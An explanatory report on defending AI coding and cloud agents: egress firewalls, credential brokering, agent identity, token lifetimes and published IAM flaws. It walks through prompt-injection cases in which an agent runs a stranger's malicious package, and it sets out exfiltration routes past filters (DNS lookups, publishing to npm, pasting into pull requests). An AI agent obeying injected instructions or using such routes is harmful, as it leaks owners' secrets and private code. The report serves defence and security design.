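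Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to misconfiguration. This is fair, since an agent that answers strangers in public rarely needs to read private code. But each of the three settings involved is reasonable by itself, and a busy author could easily miss what they allow together. The October release added what Rojas calls enclaves, designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

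It is also unclear how many agents run behind these protections, because GitHub has not published adoption figures. No pipeline uses Agentic Workflows by default. Projects can keep running agents as ordinary steps, and those that do will not benefit from it until someone rewrites their workflows.

### How much authority agents have in practice

The harm an agent can do depends on the authority its owners give it. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority.

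Data-plane authority covers work within a single run, such as writing a patch or repeating a test. Control-plane authority covers the rules of the pipeline, including workflow files, deployment policies and approval steps. A bad rule can do more damage than a bad patch because it can affect every later release instead of one change.

Barnes and colleagues examined research prototypes and commercial products, including those of GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google. They found none that lets an agent change a pipeline's rules without human approval. They call this arrangement bounded autonomy, in which an agent chooses its actions within a limited range and a person decides whether to accept the result. Safety depends on controls around the agent, such as pull request reviews and repository permissions. None of the systems had built-in safety constraints that would work without these controls.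 The paper is not a systematic review, and it relies partly on vendors' public documentation, which shows how companies intend customers to use their products.

Counts of the files agents change are broadly consistent with this picture. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 711,923 file changes by five coding agents, using data from October 2025. About 1.1% of the changes (7,817) were to pipeline configuration files, and almost 97% of those were for GitHub Actions. The 3.25% given in the paper's abstract is the share for all YAML files, a format that many other programs also use.

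Such changes are less rare when measured by pull request. About 7% of the agents' pull requests (2,383) changed a pipeline file. Maintainers merged 67.8% of these, compared with 71.8% of the others, so they seem to have been only slightly more cautious about pipeline changes. Builds succeeded about 75% of the time in both groups. A successful build shows that the new configuration works, but a workflow that gives its token too much access would also pass.

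Even under "bounded autonomy", an agent's workflow changes can also take effect before a human approves them. GitHub normally takes the workflow file from the triggering commit, so an agent whose token lets it edit workflow files can run its own version before anyone reviews the pull request. The reviewer decides whether the change is merged, but the run may already have used the project's secrets.

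Barnes and colleagues expect the boundary to come under pressure as companies extend agents' authority in small steps. A team might first let an agent write patches, then edit workflow files, and later adjust the conditions for a release. Each step could seem reasonable even as control over releases passed from people to the agent. They propose that tests of pipeline agents should record how often people override the agents and how often the agents break their limits, as well as how many builds the agents repair. They found no standard test environment for pipelines that includes approval steps and policy limits.

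## Controlling where an agent can send data

Code that steals a secret still has to get it off the machine, usually over the network. An egress policy can block that step even after earlier defences have failed to stop the agent from following an injected instruction and a malicious package from finding a valuable key. How well the policy works depends on how much of each connection the filter enforcing it can inspect and whether code on the machine can turn the filter off.

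### What a filter can see

A program that contacts a website usually looks up the site's domain name to get an IP address, then connects to that address. It then sends a web request containing a method (such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit a form), a path on the site and often some data. A filter can check the address, the domain name or the request.

An address filter applies to every kind of traffic, including non-web traffic. However, large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from one address and often move sites between addresses, so a list of allowed addresses can admit unintended sites and quickly go out of date.

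A domain filter can refuse to look up names that are not on its list, or it can check the name that a program normally sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection. A malicious program can evade the first check by connecting to an address it already knows, and the second by sending a permitted name while connecting to another site on the same hosting service. A lookup can also leak data. If a script looks up stolen text as a subdomain of a domain the thief owns, the thief's name server receives the text.

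A request filter reads a request's method and path, and sometimes its data. Encryption normally hides all of these, so the filter has to decrypt the connection, check the request and encrypt it again. The machine must trust the filter's certificate. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* says that Google adds such a certificate automatically when it packages an agent from source code, but customers who supply their own container have to install it themselves. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* says that the firewall in GitHub Agentic Workflows also has to intercept encrypted traffic before it can restrict paths.

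In the failing-test example, suppose the policy allows traffic only to the code host and the package registry, and the stranger's installation script has already read the developer's access token. The table shows what each type of filter could do about different ways of sending the token out.

| How the token leaves | Address filter | Domain filter | Request filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the stranger's own server | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
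| Connection to a site that shares the registry's address | Allows it | Blocks it, unless the script announces the registry's name | Blocks it |
| Text hidden in a domain lookup | Allows it if the machine can use an ordinary lookup service | Blocks it if the filter also covers lookups | Does not see it |
| New package published on the registry | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it if the rule permits only downloads |
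| Text pasted into the pull request | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it, unless the filter also scans the text |

### Filters inside and outside the machine

Anyone with administrator rights on a machine can rewrite its network settings and stop its security software. Code in a build job often has these rights, because GitHub's Linux runners let a job use them without a password. A filter on the same machine can catch mistakes and simple malware, but a skilled attacker may be able to disable it.

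GitHub's hosted runners are virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger physical one. A virtual machine's network card is simulated too, so everything it sends first goes to software on the physical host. If a filter runs there or further along the route, an administrator inside the virtual machine can't access it, and their traffic will still reach it whatever settings they change.

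An attacker would then have to break out of the virtual machine, which is difficult, or find a credential for managing the filter, which a company can keep out of its pipelines. The attacker's easiest option is usually to send the data to a permitted destination, and moving the filter does not prevent that.

### GitHub's planned firewall

In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub acknowledged that its hosted runners allowed unrestricted outbound access. It said this made data easy to steal, let jobs download dependencies from any registry, and left no clear way to tell expected traffic from unexpected.

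The planned firewall would run outside the virtual machine, so it would keep working even if an attacker gained full control inside. An organisation could permit particular domains and address ranges, restrict request methods, and set encryption requirements. In monitoring mode, the firewall would record every outbound request and link it to the workflow run, job, step and command that made it. In enforcement mode, it would block anything the organisation had not permitted.

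GitHub planned a public preview of the egress firewall within six to nine months, or between late September and late December 2026. In late October, Zorz (2026) described four new GitHub security features in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*. They included a separate firewall for packages but not the egress firewall. The roadmap gives no date for general availability, and it is hard to estimate one from GitHub's other releases because their preview periods varied widely. Organisations will write the policies themselves, so a project that writes none will presumably keep unrestricted access.

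GitHub knew about the risk by at least April 2024, when it recommended outbound rules, set through Azure private networking, to reduce data theft from runners (GitHub, 2024). In July 2025, it described limited internet access as the default for its Copilot coding agent (GitHub, 2025). For at least eight months after that, Copilot had a firewall by default, while a rival company's agent running as an ordinary workflow step on a GitHub-hosted machine had none.

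### What customers can use in the meantime

Azure private networking places a GitHub-hosted runner inside a network that the customer controls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The customer's existing firewall rules then apply to the runner automatically. These rules are enforced outside the runner, which is also the main advantage of the planned firewall. The customer needs an Azure network and someone to manage it, and GitHub describes the feature as one for its larger runners, a paid class of machine. It is a reasonable choice for a big company, but a volunteer project is unlikely to use it.

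A project can also move its jobs to another company's runners. Depot, which rents out machines for GitHub Actions, added outbound filtering in June 2025 (Batista, 2025, *Now available*). Customers can write rules for addresses, address ranges and host names. Depot's runners permit every connection by default, so they are no stricter than GitHub's until a customer changes the setting (Depot's *Use egress filters for GitHub Actions runners* describes how).

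A competitor, Namespace, has made a similar filter generally available. Namespace's *Changelog #21* also announces a dashboard that lists every outbound connection by domain and shows which ones the filter blocked. The dashboard covers much of what GitHub plans for its monitoring mode, which would also identify the command behind each request.

Projects that stay on GitHub's runners can add StepSecurity's Harden-Runner, which can record or block outbound connections. In July 2026 the company extended blocking to macOS and Windows runners. StepSecurity doesn't control GitHub's physical hosts, so Harden-Runner has to run on the same virtual machine as the job it protects. A malicious program that gains administrator rights on that machine could interfere with Harden-Runner.

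In announcing the July release, Kurmi (2026) argued that the past year's most damaging attacks on GitHub Actions all relied on an outbound connection to send out stolen secrets. He cited Megalodon and another campaign, GhostAction, in which malicious workflows stole more than 3,000 secrets. StepSecurity sells protection against such connections, but the argument is sound for attacks of this kind. A filter would have been useful even if the owner had not noticed the malicious workflow.

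### Copilot's built-in firewall

Copilot's cloud agent works in the background on a development machine powered by GitHub Actions and opens a pull request when it finishes. Its firewall and a recommended list of permitted sites are both on by default. The list includes package registries for 12 programming languages, common container registries (which store packaged software environments) and the sites that supply operating system updates, so the agent can install most dependencies without anyone configuring the firewall.

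Administrators can add their own entries to the firewall's allowlist. An entry for a domain also permits all of its subdomains, while an entry for a web address permits only the given path on that site and anything below it. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. An unexpected address may be the reviewer's first sign of an injected instruction.

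According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover the steps that set up the machine, nor does it cover servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall and advises customers not to treat it as a complete security solution.

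The gap for MCP servers matters because these servers often exist to contact other systems. An attacker who can get Copilot to call such a server may be able to send data through it, bypassing the firewall. Setup steps run commands that the project's developers chose in advance, so an injected instruction can't easily change them, but a malicious dependency installed during setup could contact any server.

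Repository administrators can disable Copilot cloud agent's firewall. Since April 2026, organisations have been able to prevent this by enforcing one setting across all their repositories, but by default each repository's administrators still choose (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Copilot's local sandbox, which became generally available in October (GitHub, 2026), can also restrict internet access on developers' own machines.

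### The package firewall

The package firewall, which GitHub (2026) released in public preview on 20 October, sits between a machine and the package registry and checks each package before installation. Many attacks now run during installation, before anyone has used the package's code, so keeping a malicious package out may remove the need to block its traffic later.

An administrator can set the firewall to block packages with known malware or vulnerabilities, and packages that lack a proof of origin their earlier versions had. A cooldown rule can also hold back new versions for a set period, which gives security researchers time to find malicious ones. Zorz quotes GitHub's Adam Leftik as saying the rule relies on release dates in the package's metadata.

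In the failing-test example, a cooldown would block the stranger's helper package if it had been published that week. The stranger could get around the cooldown by publishing the package a month before writing the bug report. This would be riskier, because scanners would have a month to find the malicious script, but few people look closely at a package that nobody uses.

The preview is open only to GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers, handles only npm packages, and protects only machines configured to use it. An agent on such a machine could point npm back at the public registry, for example to get a package it needed that the firewall had refused. To make the check compulsory, a company also has to block direct access to the registry. On GitHub's standard runners, the planned egress firewall would do this.

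### Google's Agent Gateway

Cloud providers also host agents that don't build software, such as assistants that answer customers or search company records. Agent Gateway is the network control for agents on Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record a private preview on 22 April 2026 and general availability on 18 June. In *What's new in IAM*, Hemrajani explains why Google built it, arguing that agents behave unpredictably and that a company needs one place to stop them from reaching unauthorised services.

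An administrator first registers the destinations that agents may use, including tools, other agents and web services. When an agent attached to the gateway sends a request, the gateway decrypts it and checks the agent's cryptographic identity and whether that agent has permission to use the destination. If the request goes to an MCP tool, the gateway can also check the tool's name and whether it can change data or only read it. Customers can add Model Armor, a Google service that scans traffic for sensitive data and injected instructions.

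This design has two advantages over a plain list of domains. Its rules can differ between agents, so a customer-service agent and a payroll agent can have different access. The rules can also distinguish between actions at the same destination. In an example from Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, one rule lets a support agent read customers' tickets, and a second forbids it from updating or deleting database records.

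Google Cloud's Agent Gateway blocks unregistered destinations by default, according to the *Agent Gateway overview*, but it protects only the agents that a customer has attached to it. A team can deploy an agent without attaching it unless the company sets an organisation-wide policy that rejects any agent without an approved gateway.

The gateway also has technical limits:

- It handles only web traffic, so a company needs another control for an agent that connects to a database directly.
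- The detailed rules about tools apply only to MCP traffic.
- Customers cannot attach an agent created before 29 April 2026, so they have to deploy older agents again.
- All agents in the same project and region must use the same outbound gateway, although their permissions can differ.
- An attached agent loses access to one of Google's threat detection services and to a feature for testing new versions on part of the traffic.

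Using the gateway means losing threat detection, which is odd for a security control. The gateway also does not support VPC Service Controls, Google's established system for keeping data inside a defined group of cloud resources. When Google announced preview support for agents in VPC Service Controls in April, Hemrajani presented it as the way to prevent data theft. Google's separate sandboxes for running shell commands and browsers do support VPC Service Controls, and they became generally available on 9 September, according to Google Cloud.

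### When a permitted site accepts uploads

Namespace's *Protecting Your Workloads with Egress Filtering* says that with a list of permitted domains, a malicious dependency can still run but has nowhere to send the data it collects. This is true only if no permitted site will accept the data, and the sites a coding agent most needs are built to accept uploads.

In the tj-actions, Nx and GitLost cases, the exposed data appeared on GitHub itself, which any GitHub pipeline has to be able to reach.

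An attacker can upload stolen data without the victim's credentials. A malicious installation script can contain a key for the attacker's own npm account and use it to publish a stolen token as a new package. npm uses the same domain for downloads and uploads, so a domain filter can't block uploads without also blocking downloads. Copilot's recommended allowlist includes many such registries, and its rules can specify a domain or a path but not an HTTP method.

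Cloud storage has a similar weakness. Google's storage service, for example, can serve every customer from one domain, so a rule that permits the domain would let an agent save a report to its company's storage but also write to an attacker's. VPC Service Controls can distinguish between the two, which makes Agent Gateway's lack of support for them more serious.

Request-level rules close some of these routes. With GitHub's planned firewall, a company could permit only GET requests to the package registry, which would stop the script from publishing there. A GET request can still carry stolen text in its path, but an attacker can read that text only if they can see the requests the site receives. An attacker normally can't see npm's traffic, but some hosting services show the owner of a page every address that visitors request.

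These rules do not help with the pull request, because the agent has to be able to write one. A narrow rule could limit the agent to one repository, but if that repository is public, anyone can read what the agent writes there. A scanner might recognise a pasted token, but a malicious script could encode the token first to disguise it.

It is safer to keep credentials away from the agent. The proxy in GitHub Agentic Workflows does this for the key to the AI model. The general method, credential brokering, can also cover other keys. A broker outside the sandbox checks each request before adding the key. Google Cloud's Agent Identity Auth Manager, which entered preview in April 2026, handles the credentials and tokens of agents that act on behalf of users.

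With a broker in the failing-test example, the stranger's script would find no access token to copy. It could still make requests through the broker, so the broker would need to limit which requests it carries out. If the broker also removed from requests any credential it had not supplied, the script could not use the attacker's npm account either.

Brokering protects credentials but not the data an agent must read to do its work, such as the customer complaints it summarises or the private code it repairs. If the same agent can write to a public place, a successful prompt injection can make it publish that data there without breaking any rule about where it may send data. Operators can address this by not giving one agent both private data and public write access, or by having a person approve what it publishes.

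### The cost of a strict list

Strict lists can stop agents from working, which is one reason vendors leave so many of these controls off. Agent Gateway matches each domain name exactly and does not accept wildcards. Google lists nine services as essential for an agent, and these have up to 20 host names in total because some use separate names for different regions or types of connection. If an administrator forgets to permit access to the language model, the agent may fail to deploy.

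Copilot applies each domain entry to its subdomains too, which causes fewer failures but can allow more than the administrator intended. If a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, an entry for the company's domain also allows every customer's site, including one run by an attacker.

Vendors recommend watching traffic before blocking any of it. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* tells customers to start in a dry-run mode, register the services that agents use, write the rules and only then enforce them. GitHub plans the same sequence for its runners. Nothing is blocked during the observation period, and an administrator who then allows every destination seen may also allow an attacker's server.

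Observation works best for fixed programs. Namespace expects most jobs to need only a code host, one or two registries and a few other services, so their allowlists are usually short and stable. An agent's traffic is harder to predict. An agent that has spent a month repairing tests may then need the documentation for an unfamiliar library, and the firewall will block the request if nobody has listed that site.

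Someone then has to decide whether to add the site to the list. Copilot's warnings make the decision easier by showing the command behind the request, but each addition normally stays on the list after the task ends. Over time, the list can grow to include every site that any task has needed. Copilot's lists apply to a repository or an organisation, and Agent Gateway's permissions apply to an agent, so with either product an administrator would have to remove the extra access by hand after the task.

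## Cloud identity for an agent and for a single task

Network rules limit which services an agent can contact, but what it may do within them depends mainly on the identity sent with each request. A company that runs agents in a cloud therefore has to choose an identity for them and decide how long their access lasts.

### Shared, borrowed and separate identities

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the week's customer complaints in a ticket system. The agent could log in with a service account that several agents share, with the manager's login, or with an identity of its own.

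| Arrangement | Permissions | Attribution | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything that any agent on the account needs | The log shows the account but not which agent used it | Closing the account stops every agent that uses it |
| Borrowed user login | Everything the user may do | The log shows the user | Cancelling the login also locks out the user |
| Identity of the agent's own | Whatever an administrator grants this agent | The log can show the agent, and the user it acts for | An administrator can disable this agent alone |

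If the complaints agent shares an account with an agent that pays refunds, it can pay refunds too, and nobody can tell from the account name which agent paid a refund by mistake. If it uses the manager's login, it has all of her access.

DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* recommends giving each agent a separate identity and an accountable owner. This immediately makes it easier to attribute an agent's actions and revoke its access. It also makes narrow permissions possible but doesn't guarantee them, because an administrator in a hurry can still grant too much. Kalyanasundaram cites an industry report that counted about 144 software identities for every human identity in companies and found that the overwhelming majority had more privileges than they needed.

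### From proof of identity to a short-lived token

An agent with its own identity still has to prove it. With workload identity, it needs no stored password or key, because the platform vouches for software that it started itself. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how this can work for agents:

1. The platform starts the agent and checks evidence about it, such as where it is running and which software it was built from.
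2. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the platform gives the agent an identifier and a short-lived certificate. Many systems use SPIFFE, an open standard whose identifiers look like web addresses and name the organisation and the workload.
3. The agent uses a private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it. The key itself never crosses the network.
4. An authorization server checks what the agent may do and issues an access token for a particular service.
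5. The agent presents the token to that service, which checks that it is genuine, current and sufficient for the request.

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A bound token works only with the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can still use the token and key there.

Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never receives a credential. The harness can meet this requirement by adding the token to each request after the model has chosen an action, but a malicious script on the same machine could still steal the token, as in the failing-test example.

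### Acting on behalf of a user

The steps so far identify the complaints agent to the ticket system, but they don't show that the manager asked it to call. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to someone's account, addresses this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how software can trade one token for another, with two kinds of result. Under delegation, the new token names both the manager and the agent. Under impersonation, it names only the manager, so the ticket system cannot tell the two apart.

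To get a delegated token, the agent sends the authorization server one token that represents the manager and another that represents itself. It also states which service it needs to use and what it needs to do there. The manager's token can specify who may act for her, which lets the server refuse any other agent that obtains it. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token with the manager as the subject (`sub`) and the agent as the actor (`act`).

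Suppose some complaints are in Spanish, and the complaints agent asks a translation agent for help. It calls the translation agent with a token meant for that agent, which then exchanges the token for one that the ticket system accepts. The two agents would hold these tokens for the ticket system:

| Field | Complaints agent | Translation agent |
|---|---|---|
| `aud`, the service that should accept the token | Ticket system | Ticket system |
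| `sub`, the person behind the request | The manager | The manager |
| `act`, the software making the request | Complaints agent | Translation agent, with the complaints agent recorded inside as an earlier actor |
| `scope`, the permitted actions | Read tickets and add comments | Read tickets |
| `exp`, the expiry time | Five minutes after issue | One minute after issue |

The translation agent has less access than the agent that called it. Kalyanasundaram argues that delegation should only ever narrow authority in this way, but the token exchange standard leaves that decision to the authorization server's policy. The standard also lets the server issue an impersonation token, so a company can adopt the standard and still lose track of which agent acted.

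A service must also ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. If the complaints agent were untrusted, the ticket system could not reject the translation agent's request for that reason, so the authorization server has to apply any such restriction during the exchange. Broad requests are also risky, because an agent that requests permission to read and delete at two services is requesting both permissions at both services.

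Exchanging a token normally doesn't cancel the old one. Cancelling the old token may not cancel the new one, because Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation. If the manager withdraws her consent, the complaints agent might lose access while the translation agent keeps it until its own token expires.

Developers can also reverse the fields. *IAM Design for Multi-Tenant AI Platforms*, by the blogger woxff, gives a sample token with the agent as the subject and the customer as the actor, and cites the standard for it. A service that followed the standard would treat the customer as acting for the agent.

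### Google, Microsoft and AWS

The three largest cloud companies now offer identities made for agents. In each product, an identity represents an agent rather than a session or a task.

| | Google Agent Identity | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | AWS AgentCore Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the identity stands for | One deployed agent | One agent account, created from a template | One agent, across its deployments |
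| How the agent proves it | A certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically | The template's credentials | A workload access token |
| Access on a user's behalf | A credential manager handles the user's consent and tokens | The token names the user as subject and the agent as actor | A vault releases a credential only to the agent and user who obtained it |
| Release stage | Generally available on Agent Runtime since April 2026 | Generally available since May 2026 | Generally available since October 2025 |

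Google's design does the most to prevent credential theft. According to Google Cloud, agents do not share identities by default, developers cannot create long-lived keys for an agent's identity, and no other account can impersonate that identity. Access tokens for Google's services work only with the agent's certificate. External services may still require an ordinary API key or password, which the credential manager stores.

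Some related controls arrived later than the identity itself. When Hemrajani announced general availability for Agent Runtime, the credential manager and the policies that cap the most an agent can reach were in preview. Rules that could require a person to approve sensitive actions were "coming soon".

Microsoft uses a template called a blueprint for agent identities. In Microsoft's example, several regional teams deploy a sales assistant, and each team's agent has its own identity. Administrators can disable all these agents at once or withdraw a permission from all of them at once. Each identity can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent.

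The agents have no credentials of their own and obtain tokens through the blueprint. This leaves fewer credentials to manage, but anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could presumably obtain tokens for every agent made from it. Those credentials can include a client secret, essentially a password for software, which is the kind of stored key that workload identity is meant to replace. According to Microsoft, agents also inherit the OAuth permissions that an administrator grants to their blueprint.

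HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026) dates general availability to 1 May, but Microsoft still lists the guided setup for creating blueprints and identities as a preview. A policy for abandoned agents, which an administrator has to turn on, is also in preview. According to entradiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, the policy notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

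AWS bases agent identity on ordinary workload identity. *Understanding workload identities*, from AWS, explains that AWS creates an identity automatically when a customer deploys an agent through AgentCore, and that customers can create one manually for an agent hosted elsewhere. The agent uses its identity to get a workload access token, which it then uses to access stored credentials for other services.

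AWS limits each stored credential to the agent and user who obtained it, so an agent working for one employee should not be able to open another employee's calendar. This depends on identifying the user correctly. In *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity*, heeki shows that when the caller logs in with an AWS account, the agent receives no token from the user, so the caller writes the user's identifier into a request header instead. AWS allows only trusted callers to do this, but a faulty or compromised one could presumably name the wrong person.

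None of the products is well suited to creating a new identity for every task. On Google's platform, an agent that a customer deletes and deploys again gets a new identity, even if its name and code are the same. An administrator has to grant permissions to the new identity and remove the old grants by hand. Microsoft's identities can take a moment to become usable, so a program that creates several linked objects quickly may get errors. Microsoft also limits some outside management platforms to 250 agent identities per blueprint, and a busy agent that needed a new identity for each task could reach that limit in a morning. Customers who want per-task access on these platforms therefore have to rely mainly on narrow, short-lived tokens.

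### Published flaws and the vendors' responses

Researchers have found serious weaknesses around all three products, mostly in the accounts and roles that surround the agent's identity.

The flaw at Google concerned the default account that agents used when customers did not supply their own. For *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed a malicious test agent on Google's platform. The agent requested its machine's credentials from an internal Google service and received those of a Google-managed account shared across a project. With these, the researchers could read all the data in the project's cloud storage and download restricted software from Google's own repositories. Google confirmed, however, that the account could not alter its production software.

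Google revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default account with a dedicated one that has only the permissions the agent needs. Agent Identity would also help, because a stolen token would not work without the agent's certificate. But it would not stop a hijacked agent from using excessive permissions on its own machine.

An AWS toolkit that helps developers deploy their first agents had a similar problem. The toolkit automatically created a role for the agent, but Unit 42 found that the role's permissions extended to other agents in the same AWS account. An attacker who took over one agent could download another agent's software image, find the second agent's memory identifier there, and use that identifier to read or change its stored conversations. An agent with this role could also run code through tools with greater privileges than its own.

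Unit 42 reported the flaw in November 2025. AWS responded by warning in its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing, and told the researchers that the roles should "never be used in a production system". The warning protects only customers who read it and then write a better role. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* still describes the automatic roles, although it now directs developers to a newer tool.

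Microsoft Entra represents programs as accounts called service principals, and agent identities are a special type of these. Microsoft created an administrator role that was supposed to manage only agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* showed that someone with this role could become the owner of an unrelated service principal, add a new secret to it and log in as that program. In a demonstration, the researchers took over a service principal with full administrator rights. Microsoft fixed this flaw in the product.

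Silverfort, an identity security company, reported the problem on 1 March 2026, while the product was in preview. Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April. Few customers had assigned the role, so the immediate danger was limited. But about 99% of the organisations Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal that an attacker could have targeted. Slightly more than half of the organisations already used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100.

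### A sixty-minute token for a four-minute task

A token that outlives its task gives a thief extra time for no benefit to the user. Suppose the complaints agent performs a four-minute task 1,000 times a day, with a new token for each run. If each token lasts 60 minutes, it remains valid for 56 minutes after the work is done. Over a day, this adds up to

1,000 × 56 minutes = 56,000 minutes, or about 933 hours.

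The total can exceed 24 hours because many tokens are valid at the same time. The table assumes that the tasks start evenly throughout the day.

| | 60-minute token | 5-minute token | Token that ends with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity left after each task | 56 minutes | 1 minute | None |
| Total leftover validity per day | 933 hours | 17 hours | None |
| Average number of valid tokens at any moment | 42 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

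With a 60-minute token lifetime, an attacker who could read every valid token at a given moment would find about 42, of which about 39 would belong to finished tasks. Shortening the lifetime to five minutes removes over 98% of the time tokens stay valid after their tasks end, so a company can get most of the benefit without detecting exactly when each task ends.

Ending a token early can be difficult because many services verify its signature and expiry time themselves, without checking with the issuer whether it has been cancelled. Giving tokens a short lifetime and renewing them for longer tasks avoids this problem.

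Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, proposes such a design, with tokens that last five minutes by default. Agents can renew a token a limited number of times but cannot gain permissions by renewing it. He calculates that if 100 agents did two-minute tasks with 15-minute tokens, the tokens would stay valid for a total of 21,666 hours a day after their tasks ended. This assumes that each agent does 1,000 tasks a day, but an agent working around the clock could complete only 720. The corrected total is at most 15,600 hours, which still supports his argument.

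woxff describes why long lifetimes persist in practice. Teams choose one hour because the documentation suggests it. When a long task fails because its token has expired, they extend the lifetime for every task.

These hours measure how long a thief could use a token, not how much damage they could do. A script can copy a database in seconds, and an agent that follows an injected instruction does so while its token is still valid. Short lifetimes help most against someone who later finds a token in a log or a stolen file. In September, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published final guidelines on protecting tokens from such misuse.

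### When a task's needs are unknown in advance

Limiting a token's permissions is harder than limiting its lifetime, because someone has to know what the task requires, and an agent may act differently on each run. Artis argues that companies then either grant enough access for everything the agent might do or try to remove excess permissions afterwards.

He recommends a broker that issues credentials when each task starts. The program that launches the agent specifies what the agent needs, and the broker checks this against a fixed upper limit for the application. This is better than setting permissions once at deployment, because the launching program has already received the request. But that program still has to predict the agent's needs before the agent has read anything.

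Suppose the complaints agent finds a ticket about a double charge and requests access to the billing database. If the broker automatically grants any request below the upper limit, an attacker could write a complaint that gets the agent to request billing records. If the broker denies the request, the summary will be incomplete. The broker could ask the manager, but she may have started the task so she could do something else.

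Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the task into permissions before the agent requests access. They put the method out of scope, so their proposal leaves the hardest part of per-task access unsolved.

One existing partial method, suggested by woxff, is to give each type of task a fixed set of permissions. An agent that summarises documents would start with read access and exchange its token for another when it needed to save the result. The platform would log the exchange, and the original token would keep its limited permissions. This works well for routine jobs, but woxff has seen teams add permissions to an existing token type for each new kind of task until it allowed almost everything.

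AWS advises customers to review which permissions their agents have used, write policies from that record, and set a limit on what those policies can allow. Writing policies from past use has the same drawbacks as building a list of permitted websites from observed traffic.

For a request outside the expected permissions, Kalyanasundaram suggests pausing the agent until a person approves, for example through a message to the user's phone. A company could sensibly start with read access, allow routine additions automatically, and require approval for billing records or payments. The company would have to define those categories itself and keep approval requests infrequent enough that people still read them.

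### The dispute over a new kind of identity

Engineers disagree about whether agents need a new kind of identity or whether careful use of workload identity is enough. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, think workload identity is enough. The services that an agent contacts need the same information about it as about any other program: its identifier, proof that the identifier is genuine, and whose authority it has. Existing standards can express all of this. Separate identity systems built for agents would probably repeat old mistakes and fail to work with one another.

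AWS follows this approach in its own product. Its *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* describes agent identities as workload identities with some additional attributes. The flaw Silverfort found also shows a risk of creating new types of identity, since it arose when Microsoft added agent accounts and a special role on top of an older system.

The best argument for a new form of identity is that an agent and a workload are often not the same thing. DataRobot says ordinary workload identity is enough if each agent corresponds to exactly one workload, an authoritative registry lists all the agents, and each agent keeps its identity when it restarts. But one process may run several agents, and an agent may start another inside the same process. A certificate for that process cannot show which agent made a request. DataRobot concludes that most companies will need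 a layer of agent identity above the workload.

DataRobot's argument shows that a workload certificate is sometimes too coarse, but not that agents need new methods for proving identity. The additional layer can use the same certificates and tokens, with extra fields for the agent, its owner and the user. Kalyanasundaram similarly wants systems to treat agents as a distinct type of actor, but to define that type using existing standards.

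Per-task identity does not require new technology either. In Artis's design, each run of an agent gets a SPIFFE identifier that includes the task and is never used again. A platform could issue these identifiers through ordinary workload identity if it started a separate workload for every task. This would take more time and computing power than keeping one agent running, and the platform would still need to decide which permissions to attach to each identifier.

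### Standards work at the IETF and NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has completed the standard for token exchange, but the proposals that adapt it to agents are still drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless updated, and many never become standards. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is due to expire on 7 January 2027. Even if the IETF publishes it, it will be an informational document that recommends practices, not a standard.

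Other drafts address gaps in how tokens describe delegation. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards do not define a consistent way to represent the actor across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, found no common rules for preserving and checking the record of who acted when a request passes through several agents. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Until vendors agree on such rules, one company's token may name the user and every agent involved, but another company's service may be unable to interpret that record.

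The most established work concerns how agents log in. The IETF's draft framework *AI Agent Authorization* (2026) builds on two documents from its OAuth working group. One lets software log in to an authorization server with a SPIFFE identity, and the other carries a user's identity between organisations. The framework also depends on four companion proposals, including one for recording what the user agreed to.

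NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible project. One of its questions is whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or change with each task. Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project.

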